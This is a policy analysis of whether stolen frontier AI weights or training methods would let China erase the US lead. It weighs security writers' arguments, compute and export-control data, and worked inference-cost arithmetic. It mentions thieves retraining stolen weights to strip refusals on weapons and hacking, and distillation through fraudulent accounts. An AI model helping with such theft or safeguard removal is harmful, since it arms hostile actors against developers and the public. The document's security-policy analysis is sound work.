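# Would stolen AI model weights or algorithmic secrets shift the balance of power between states?

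## What can be stolen, and what is in dispute

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems, and governments increasingly see those systems as a source of national power. Building one takes a great deal of money, scarce chips and skilled people, but copying one might take much less. Politicians in Washington and some AI developers therefore warn that a rival state, by which they nearly always mean China, could catch up with the United States through theft. Other writers doubt that stolen AI would help a thief much. The benefit depends heavily on what is stolen.

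### Weights, methods and outputs

The policy research organisation RAND (2024) uses the term *frontier model* for a model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. To train one, a developer sets up a mathematical structure (the architecture) with a vast number of adjustable values, then runs huge quantities of text and other data through it while a program gradually adjusts the values to improve the output. The final values are the weights, which the model needs in order to run. The file that holds them can be terabytes in size.

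Training is expensive. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers or actions, costs little by comparison. RAND put it at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of a word. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old, and newer models use far more tokens on a hard task, but model weights are worth stealing because of this difference in cost, since the thief gets a model whose training someone else has paid for.

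A thief who has the weights needs only two other things, on RAND's account: compute (processing power) for inference, and the architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights themselves. The thief can then retrain the model lightly to remove its refusals to help with weapons or hacking, and the developer can neither watch nor cut off the use. But the file is a finished product. It does not come with the training data, the code, or the failed experiments that taught the developer what to try next. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks a weight thief learns the architecture and not much else about how to build a successor. (He adds that anyone good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the methods too.)

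Thieves can also steal methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. An insight is also an algorithmic secret while it stays unpublished. One example might be a way to reach the same performance with half the chips. Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a person can carry many of these secrets in their head and pass them on in a sentence or two. The thief of a method still has to train its own models, with its own chips, data and staff. But the method can improve every model it trains afterwards, whereas a stolen weight file gives it only one model.

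A rival can also copy a model without breaking into the developer's servers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on an industrial scale. Anthropic alleges more than 16 million exchanges with its models through fraudulent accounts, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The result of distillation is an imitation whose quality depends on how many answers the copier collects and how well it trains on them.

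### The claim that theft would erase the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do the intellectual work people do). He argues that none of the money and talent the United States puts into AI will matter if China can steal the weights or the key algorithmic secrets. His argument about weights is quite different from his argument about secrets, but people who repeat his conclusion often treat them as the same.

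He concedes that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe behind the model would not do much for the Chinese government. He fears the theft of a later model, one able to do the work of an AI researcher. A state that stole such a model could set many copies of it to work on AI research, with each improvement yielding better researchers in turn, and could catch up even from far behind. In that case, he writes, "Any lead the US had would vanish." His claim about weights holds only if the model speeds up research a great deal and the thief has enough chips to run it.

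He was worried about the theft of secrets from the labs of 2024. His estimate starts from a trend in which better methods make compute about half an order of magnitude (roughly 3.2 times) more efficient each year, so the same result takes about a third of the computation. At that rate, two years of unpublished methods are equivalent to a cluster of chips ten times larger, and four years of them to a cluster a hundred times larger. He estimates that American export controls on chips raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, so a leak of one year's secrets would roughly cancel their effect. This holds only if the thief has none of these methods already and would find none of them on its own, which the other side denies.

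He also forecast that American labs, with the security they had then, would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by about the middle of 2026, a period that has now ended. If they could keep their secrets, he expected them to be years ahead. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his April 2026 testimony to a congressional commission on relations with China, Andrew Lohn (2026) said that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders. One would expect a lag of that length if the secrets leaked as forecast, but also if little leaked and the American lead was never going to be years.

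Aschenbrenner argues that matching American models could be enough for China to win, because China might build much larger clusters and proceed with less caution. He also thinks the size of any lead the United States keeps matters. A lead of one or two years would leave time to make a dangerous system safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a breakneck race. Russia, Iran and North Korea also have capable hackers.

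On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He warned that Chinese theft of an advanced model's weights could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click, and that theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of Alexandra Alper's Reuters story. Khanna asked the companies to describe their defences and to provide data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights illegally.

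Khanna's warning, as Alper reports it, concerns advanced weights in general and omits Aschenbrenner's condition that the model be able to do AI research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, likewise says that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is hard to reconcile with Lohn's figure of half a year. A copy of today's best model can bring a country only up to today's frontier, so a country six months behind cannot gain years from it directly. "Years" could be right if the country were much further behind, if a larger gap opened later, or if the stolen model sped up the country's own work.

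### The reply

The opposing view is that a stolen asset helps only an actor with the compute and skilled staff to exploit it, and that an actor with both (a near-peer) would soon have reached the same point without stealing anything. Several writers supply parts of this argument, but those who supply the most do not draw its full conclusion.

The first constraint is compute. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, observes that algorithmic secrets are valuable only when used on computing hardware, which governments can control more easily than ideas. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), China has enough compute to train individual competitive models, but its smaller total stock limits how many it can train at once and how widely it can deploy them. China would have to run a stolen model on that same stock. Countries with less compute are more limited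 still. Banerjee argues that a state like Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen OpenAI model, since it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices.

Skill is also hard to steal. Lohn's example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the most advanced chips. Building one is difficult even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers hold in their heads. He expects this protection to weaken because companies are now writing down more of what their people know so that AI agents can use it, and thieves can copy those records.

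The evidence that a near-peer would match the frontier without theft is mostly about how close developers are to one another. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of large model. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because an American lab's closest competitor is usually another American lab. In the same passage, he says that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms were further behind than some commentators appreciated, largely because they lacked compute. Banerjee supports the claim with open-weight models, which anyone can download. He reasons that if these models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, stolen frontier weights add little to what a state can get for free.

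Lohn also concludes that, until recently, China's reasons for stealing AI were limited. He told the commission that American companies are racing for the most capable system at almost any cost, while Chinese developers have been racing for wide adoption with free models that are good enough for many purposes. China also blocks American AI services and has held back from buying American chips that Washington was willing to let it have.

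Together, these arguments weaken the strong claim, because they imply that a thief is either too weak to use the model or too strong to need it. But a state could fall between the two, with plenty of chips and engineers but still a year behind. Much also depends on what "soon" means, since a six-month delay that a chatbot company can tolerate may be intolerable for a military in a crisis.

The sceptical writers acknowledge at least some of this. Brundage ultimately favours protecting the weights of the most capable models because it matters who has them. Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He imagines a system that multiplies a lab's research pace by five, which would make it far easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. Lohn thinks China's motives are already changing because the leading models have begun to give an advantage in cyber operations.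 Mythos, an Anthropic model that has alarmed security specialists, is not generally available, so by his reasoning China would have to steal it to find out what it can do.

Aschenbrenner and Banerjee therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both think that the weights of an ordinary released model are of little value to a thief, but that the weights of an automated researcher would be very valuable. Both also place a high value on algorithmic secrets. Banerjee expects stolen weights to yield little research insight because those secrets do not come with them. They differ more on how much of a lead there is to lose before an automated researcher exists. Aschenbrenner expected a lead of years if the labs kept their secrets, while Banerjee allows that free models may be only a couple of months behind.

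### The public record

Evidence from actual thefts could settle some of this, but there is very little of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still seems to be true. Alper, writing about the Khanna letters, said that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights have come to light.

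The difference between "few" cases and "none" probably depends on what one counts. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably: a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta was already sharing its weights with outside researchers when a copy appeared online, and within months it published the next version's weights itself. We can learn little from either leak about what a state could do with a closely guarded frontier model.

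Other incidents came close to weight theft. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, which Rep. Latta's office described in a letter as "not model-weight theft". The distinction matters because a developer can shut off access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall a stolen copy. Lohn refers to a spring 2026 leak of Anthropic's code, which was the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. One case of stolen AI know-how, involving a Google engineer named Ding, did reach the American courts. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding pasted material from Google source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a private account.

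It is hard to say how reassuring this is, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a developer may not notice. Brundage points out that a company might also be hacked without the public hearing about it. In a passage that Aschenbrenner reproduces, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said he assumed that China had penetrated every American lab and was downloading their research and code each night, but he gave no evidence. Congress does not seem to know either. In April 2026 Sen. Banks's office (2026) published a letter asking AI companies whether they believe they can robustly secure weights and other sensitive insights against Chinese actors, and five months later Khanna was still asking for a list of the attempts.

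### What would count as a material shift

With no known case of a state running a stolen frontier model, any estimate has to come from reasoning about compute, skill and time, and from the nearest cases that do exist. It helps to fix beforehand what would count as a material shift in the balance of power. Three questions cover it:

1. How many months of lead does the theft remove?
2. How long does the gain last?
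3. What can the thief do in that time that it could not do before?

The first two are easy to confuse, but a made-up case shows how they differ. Suppose a state is six months behind, steals the weights of the best American model on the day it is finished, and needs two months to get the model working at a useful scale (its absorption time). Without the theft, it would have matched that model in month six. Instead it has the model working in month two, when the Americans are only two months further on. Its lag has fallen from six months to two, so the theft has removed four months of the American lead.

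The gain then shrinks. The American developer keeps improving its model while the stolen one stays the same, so the lag is three months by month three and five by month five. In month six the thief's own model catches up with the stolen one, and the thief is where it would have been without the theft. This assumes a single theft and steady progress on both sides. A second theft would renew the gain, and if the stolen model made the thief's researchers faster, part of the gain would last even after their own model caught up with it.

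The advantage from a stolen method lasts until others discover the same method or something better replaces it. Until then, the method improves whatever the thief trains. Afterwards, the thief keeps whatever it built in the meantime but is otherwise where it would have been without the theft.

The third question can matter more than the other two. Four months with a better model may be worth little to a state that wants a share of the software market. But an intelligence service that uses that time to find unknown flaws in an opponent's networks may keep its access to those networks long after the model is obsolete.

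## The computing power needed to use a stolen model

A thief still needs computing power to run a stolen model. One copy of a large model needs a server or two, which any state can afford. Running the model as widely as OpenAI runs its own takes hundreds of thousands of chips, and a state without them gains much less from the stolen weights.

### From a file to a running service

To get any output from a weight file, the thief needs a program that applies its tables of numbers in the right order, and that order depends on the architecture. In an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant points out that the file lists every table with its size, probably with a useful name too, and that some file formats give details of the architecture. Another guesses that, with nothing but named tables, the job could take anywhere from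 many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the design contains. (Getting Gemma, an open-weight Google model, to work properly took a fair amount of effort, this person recalls, even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code.)

That range is too wide to be much of an estimate, and it comes from forum comments, not research. But the far end probably matters little in practice. As one commenter notes, someone who can steal the weights can very likely also steal at least part of the code, after which the architecture is not too hard to work out.

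The weights must also fit into the memory of the chips. Developers rarely disclose the size of closed models, so this example uses an open-weight one. Mistral Large 4, from France's Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, which are the individual values in the weights. At one byte each, they take up about 1.05 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a standard unit of compute, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a typical server contains eight of them. Two such servers have 1.28 terabytes, enough for the weights and some working space. The later H200 has 141 gigabytes, so one server of eight has just enough memory for the weights.

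The 16 chips needed to run one copy are affordable even on the black market. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a broker arranging a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, which is $50,000 a chip. At that price, 16 chips would cost $800,000, or about 1 percent of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

The program must also suit the thief's chips. Engineers write the parts that most affect speed for one family of chips, which a thief may not own, and those parts will not run on another. Google has a huge stock of chips it designed, called TPUs, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Code stolen from either company might therefore need rewriting to run well on Nvidia chips.

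A Chinese thief would probably want to use Huawei's Ascend chips as well, and Chinese developers have already written some of the software needed. Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has published tools for running calculations and moving data on the Ascend 950. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* reports that vLLM Ascend, an open-source project for running models on Huawei hardware, lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in stressing such progress. The listing also shows only that the model runs, not how fast. A stolen model with an unpublished design would have no ready-made support, so the thief's own engineers would have to write it, and the skill to do so may be scarcer than chips at this step.

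Running one copy of a stolen model takes little electricity. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. The same calculation for 2023, when OpenAI's chips were older, gives 1.9 kilowatts. At these rates, sixteen chips would draw between 17 and 31 kilowatts, about as much as 15 to 25 American homes.

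A cluster of 100,000 chips needs between 110 and 190 megawatts of power, a fast network, cooling, and staff to replace failed parts. China has enough electricity to power one. In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a US Federal Reserve note, Haag (2025) puts China's installed generating capacity at roughly 3,200 gigawatts, compared with 1,293 in the United States.

### How many copies a cluster can run

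For each token it produces, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter it uses. Mistral Large 4 divides most of its parameters into blocks and uses only a few blocks for any one token, so 49 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters are active at a time. (The others must still sit in memory, because the next token may need them.) Output then follows from a short formula:

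> tokens per second = chips × peak speed × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

An H100 can do at most about 2,000 trillion operations a second on one-byte numbers. If it achieves 10 percent of that peak in practice, a share known as its utilisation, it does 200 trillion useful operations a second. Each token takes 98 billion operations, so the chip produces about 2,000 tokens a second.

Ten percent of peak speed is a reasonable figure because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Sixteen H100s can read about 54 terabytes a second from memory. Producing one token for one user requires reading at least the 49 gigabytes of active parameters, so the chips can produce at most about 1,100 tokens a second for that user. Their peak arithmetic speed would allow more than 300,000, so an operator who served one user at a time would leave over 99 percent of the chips' arithmetic capacity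 unused.

Operators therefore process hundreds of conversations together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Nearly every block of parameters is then in use for at least one conversation, so the chips have to read the whole 1.05 terabytes at each step, which takes about a fiftieth of a second. Each conversation can then generate up to 50 tokens a second, and reaching 10 percent utilisation takes about 650 simultaneous conversations.

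The table extends these assumptions to larger clusters. A "conversation" here means any stream of work that receives 50 tokens a second, whether a person is reading the output or an AI agent is working alone.

| H100 chips | Copies of the file in memory | Tokens per second | Simultaneous conversations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 33,000 | 650 | 17–31 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 62 | 2 million | 41,000 | 1.1–1.9 megawatts |
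| 100,000 | 6,250 | 200 million | 4.1 million | 110–190 megawatts |

A thousand chips hold only 62 copies of the model file, but together those copies can work on tens of thousands of tasks at once, so the number of "copies" depends on whether one counts files or tasks.

The last figure is optimistic for long tasks. A model keeps a record of the text so far in memory as it works, and two H100 servers have only about 230 gigabytes left after loading the weights. If each long task needed 5 gigabytes (the real amount varies a lot between models), the pair could handle 46 at once, not 650, and 1,000 chips could handle fewer than 3,000. A good operator would free more memory by spreading each copy of the weights across more chips. With one copy for every 64 chips, the same 1,000 chips could handle about 12,000 long tasks at once.

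All of these numbers could be several times too high or too low for a closed frontier model. If such a model had ten times as many active parameters, the same chips would produce a tenth as much output. A thief can also shrink the weights to half a byte each to fit more of them into the same memory, though this reduces quality somewhat.

The comparison between two states is more reliable than any of the individual figures. If both run the same model with equally good software, everything in the formula is the same for both except the number and speed of their chips, so the number of copies each can run is proportional to the compute it devotes to inference. A state with seven times as much inference compute can run seven times as many AI programmers or analysts, even if the other has closed the gap in quality by stealing the model.

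### Whether inference costs make weights less worth stealing

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, turns this into an argument about the value of the weights in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He starts from the observation that developers used to improve their models mainly through larger training runs. From late 2024, with OpenAI's o1, they also let the finished model produce far more tokens while it worked on a problem, which improves its answers but makes each one more expensive.

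He then asks what would happen if training compute levelled off at around the scale of GPT-4 while the compute spent on each task grew a hundredfold. The stolen weights would save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which better methods and chips have been cutting by a factor of about four a year. The thief would still have to pay for inference. Ord argues that at anything near the scale on which companies use the leading models, inference would be most of the total cost and far more than the training cost the thief had avoided.

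Ord's appendix gives a rough way to estimate when inference overtakes the main training run in computing power. Leaving out the exact coefficients, this happens once the model has written as many tokens as it was trained on. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens that produces 1,000 tokens per answer would reach that point after 10 billion answers. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference does, so the crossing point is nearer 30 billion answers. That is still not many for OpenAI, which has around a billion users and would need only 30 answers for each.

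Stealing the Mistral-sized model could save a state with many chips very little computing time. Suppose the developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training would have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At 30 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need nearly four months for that, but 100,000 would need little more than a day. A state that had 100,000 H100s and already knew how to train such a model would therefore save about a day of computing by stealing it. If the model had taken a hundred times as much computation to train, the theft would save almost four months.

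This valuation is too low for a thief who lacks the developer's methods, because it counts only the final training run. Developers get to that run through a long series of experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went on research and experiments, and its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports the same of the smaller Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Stealing the weights spares the thief the cost of those experiments too, at least for this one model.

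Ord's premise about training has not held up well either. He was writing soon after employees of leading labs had told reporters that much larger training runs were bringing only modest gains. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Roughly half of the computing power OpenAI used in 2025 went to research and training. Half of the later total is more than twice everything OpenAI had at the end of 2024, so the computing power it used for research and training did not level off.

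That is only an indirect test, because a company could run many more experiments without enlarging its largest training run. Epoch AI compares individual models and finds that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese ones has grown, though not dramatically. Unless Chinese training runs shrank, American ones must have grown. Epoch AI also judges that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, which fits Ord's suspicion that scaling up training improves models less than it used to. Training compute seems to have kept growing, while how much it improves models became less certain.

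Ord describes a second possibility, without applying it to theft. A developer can let a model use a great deal of inference on hard problems during training, then train a new model to give the same answers without the long working. DeepMind used a method of this kind for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program, which after 40 days of training played at about the level of a human professional even without search. If frontier developers do the same with language models, the weights will contain the results, and a thief will get them without having to run the inference. Weights would then become more valuable as developers used more inference.

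However, Ord's conclusion would hold even if training runs kept growing, because a thief who wanted to serve hundreds of millions of people would still have to pay for the chips to do it. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, and copying its model weights would not give a thief that computing power.

The computing power needed for inference is hardly a barrier to thieves who do not want to serve hundreds of millions of users. An intelligence service looking for flaws in an opponent's software might need only a small cluster. By the arithmetic above, 1,000 chips produce about 175 billion tokens a day. If each problem took 10 million tokens, enough text to fill many books, the cluster could work through about 17,500 problems a day.

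### American and Chinese shares of the world's compute

For broader uses, the ratio of US to Chinese compute matters most, and estimates of it vary by a factor of almost three. Haag estimates that the United States has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, China 14 percent and the European Union 4.8 percent, based on data up to July 2025. By that estimate, the United States has a little over five times as much as China.

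These shares describe a sample of known AI supercomputers that covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global capacity, but people often quote them as if they described all the chips in the world, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* does. Haag also calls the indicators of China's high-end compute unreliable, because China hides much of its build-up and smuggling may lead analysts to underestimate how much compute it has.

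Epoch AI starts from chip sales and finds a more lopsided split. It estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, while all Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 percent. The ratio is about fourteen to one. Google alone owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total.

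Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. The 5 percent estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent capacity. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which it describes as roughly a third of China's total compute and 3 percent of the world's. China would then have about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the world stock. Rented chips might account for a quarter of the compute Chinese companies use. If so, they had access to about 12 percent of the world's compute, and the five American companies owned roughly six times as much. This figure combines estimates made at different times, so it is only rough.

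The comparison between companies is just as uneven. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly as much as all of China had within its borders, while Google DeepMind used 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. Epoch AI also calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If Zhipu stole Anthropic's best model, it could serve far fewer customers with it than Anthropic can.

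But a government could gather far more chips than any one company has. If Beijing took control of a tenth of China's 2 million H100-equivalents, it would have 200,000. On the table's assumptions, those chips could handle about 8 million conversations at once with a stolen model of Mistral's size, or perhaps 2.5 million long tasks. The United States could run several times more, but this would still be a very large workforce for a military or a research programme. Beijing would also be taking the chips from companies that now use them.

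How painful that would be has changed quickly. In March 2025 Chinese outlets reported that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing resources stood idle, according to Haag. Many of those data centres were in rural areas, too far from users to answer them quickly. That delay would matter for a chatbot but not for an agent that works for hours by itself. By November 2026 chips were scarce. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was working at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips, an analyst says in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*.

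### Exports, rented chips and smuggling

American export policy affects how many copies of a stolen model China could run, because most of the computing power in China has come from American-designed chips. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in 2022, then partly reversed the restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and officials began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026 (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

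It has since stopped, without publicly explaining why. Beijing had also been limiting the trade, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so letting those chips in would add about 30 percent to the compute that China had at the end of 2025. The H200 is also very good for running existing models, so if the Chinese government had just stolen a frontier model, it would have an excellent reason to let the chips in.

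Renting is the other legal route, and the US has now narrowed it. In mid-November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule meant to stop customers from avoiding the restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that covered chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in a restricted country, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, more than a set amount of processing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its numbers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

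Seven hundred and fifty H100s could hold 46 copies of the Mistral-sized model. The limit can therefore hamper a company that wants to train a frontier model or serve a mass market, but it is far too high to affect a thief who needs only one copy, and it was probably never meant to. A state that had stolen a valuable model would also have reason to avoid running it in someone else's data centre, because the owner or a foreign intelligence service might notice. It can find the 16 chips needed for one copy at home.

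The effect on large-scale use could be considerable. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing resources and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 percent (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*). Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research put the rented share at roughly 30 percent in an interview with The Straits Times. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had expected rented foreign capacity to grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi chatbot, has since dropped a $150 million deal for data centre capacity in Indonesia, and Zhipu may have to delay its next model, GLM-5.5, into 2027.

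Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for smuggled compute runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how much smuggling the authorities and journalists miss. The lower end is close to the total from known allegations, most of which have not yet been tested in court. The upper end would mean that most of China's AI compute was smuggled. Trade records give some further support for a large flow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

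Chip smuggling seems to have grown quickly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 30 percent of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 6 percent. Some of the newer chips may have reached leading labs. According to Just Security, a senior American official said in February 2026 that the government believes DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia chips a generation newer than the H100 and H200.

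Even 290,000 H100-equivalents, the low estimate, have enough memory for about 18,000 copies of the Mistral-sized model. Tighter enforcement might stop China from running as many copies as American companies do, but it could not prevent China from running a stolen model.

Over the longer term, China's capacity depends on Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Huawei's AI chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, although it ships nearly as many to Chinese data centres. It shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, against Nvidia's 678,000, according to figures from the consultancy IDC cited by Exame. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would provide as much computing power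 as 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, while American output would equal about 6.9 million.

These figures are roughly consistent with each other. If Huawei kept up its pace for the whole year, it would ship over 1.1 million chips. At five to eight Huawei chips for each of Nvidia's best, that would equal about 140,000 to 230,000 Nvidia chips, which is near or somewhat above the top of the estimate.

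Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 can rival one of Nvidia's large systems on some measures, Wang told The Straits Times, but at $8 million it is too expensive for smaller Chinese developers. A state could easily pay that, but the shortage of chips is a harder problem, and each of these systems uses more of them. American companies are also adding compute much faster, so unless China imported, rented or smuggled far more compute, it could run only a shrinking fraction of the number of copies of the same model that they could.

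## What stolen training methods are worth

Better training methods let a state build stronger models with the chips it already has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue in their RAND report on protecting such methods that a rival could use stolen ones to make up for a shortage of hardware. A rival probably could to some extent, but one with far fewer chips than the United States would gain months rather than years.

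### What the thief of a method gets

The RAND report sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them. Training-time insights shape a model before and during training. They include architectures, ways to clean data, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more compute. Post-training insights improve an existing model, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers people prefer. Inference insights make the finished model faster, cheaper or more capable, for instance through more compact weights or better software around the model.

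Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the benefit of a stolen method a "generative advantage". They write that if a rival had learned RLHF before its inventors published it, the rival could have made every model it trained from then on much more usable, though it would not have gained a model.

A thief without the compute, data and engineers to carry out a stolen training recipe might still sell it to someone who has them, or use it to fill one particular gap. These shortages matter less for post-training and inference insights, which a small team can often apply to an open-weight model without a large training run.

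They use DeepSeek to illustrate how much better methods can get out of limited hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training on roughly a tenth of the compute. But DeepSeek also had plenty of hardware. Although it reported spending $5.6 million on V3's final training run, analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

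Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that theft could save an adversary years of work, but they do not estimate the impact of any particular theft. A rough estimate needs only a few numbers, most of which are in their report.

### Turning stolen methods into months

Epoch AI multiplies a developer's computing power by the efficiency of its methods to get its effective compute:

> effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the methods

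A developer whose methods are twice as efficient can train as good a model as one with twice the compute.

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leading developer's compute, and its methods are a year out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that methods improve roughly 3× a year, so the rival is about 30 times behind in effective compute (10 × 3). If it steals every method the leader has, it is still 10 times behind, because it has the same chips.

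To turn these gaps into time, we need to know how fast the frontier moves. According to the same report, the compute used to train frontier models has grown about 5× a year. Frontier effective compute therefore grows 3 × 5 = 15× a year, and the rival's lag is the time the leader took to cover the gap:

> lag in months = 12 × log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Stealing everything the leader knows about training saves the rival about five months, because it narrows the gap from 30 to 10 and so shortens the lag from about 15 months to about 10.

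In this formula, the causes of the lag add together. The rival is ten months behind because of its chips and five because of its methods, and theft removes only the five. Each further year its methods are out of date adds another five months to the lag. A theft would save two years only if the rival's methods were about five years out of date.

China's leading developers are probably closer to the frontier than this imaginary rival. Lohn estimates that Chinese models trail by about half a year, which corresponds to a roughly fourfold gap in effective compute. A tenfold shortage of training compute would by itself put them ten months behind. So either their shortage is less than tenfold, or their methods (including whatever they learn from the outputs of American models) already make up for part of it. Either way, they have less to gain from theft than the example suggests.

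The calculation also assumes that the thief can use the methods immediately. Epoch AI points out that a developer that learned everything about a rival's model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. By then its methods would be three months behind again, so it would have saved less than four months.

Stolen methods may also be worth less without the training data. Estimates of how fast methods improve usually count better data as part of the improvement, and Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count ways of curating data as insights, but not the data itself. If half of the yearly gain came from data that the thief did not take, the theft would save about two and a half months instead of five.

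### If methods improve faster than 3× a year

The 3× figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher, and all are very uncertain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. It assumes that this score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and estimates the slope from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each family with the same recipe. It then attributes frontier models' improvement at a given amount of compute to better methods. The score rose by 0.168 for each unit of (natural) log compute, and better methods added 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

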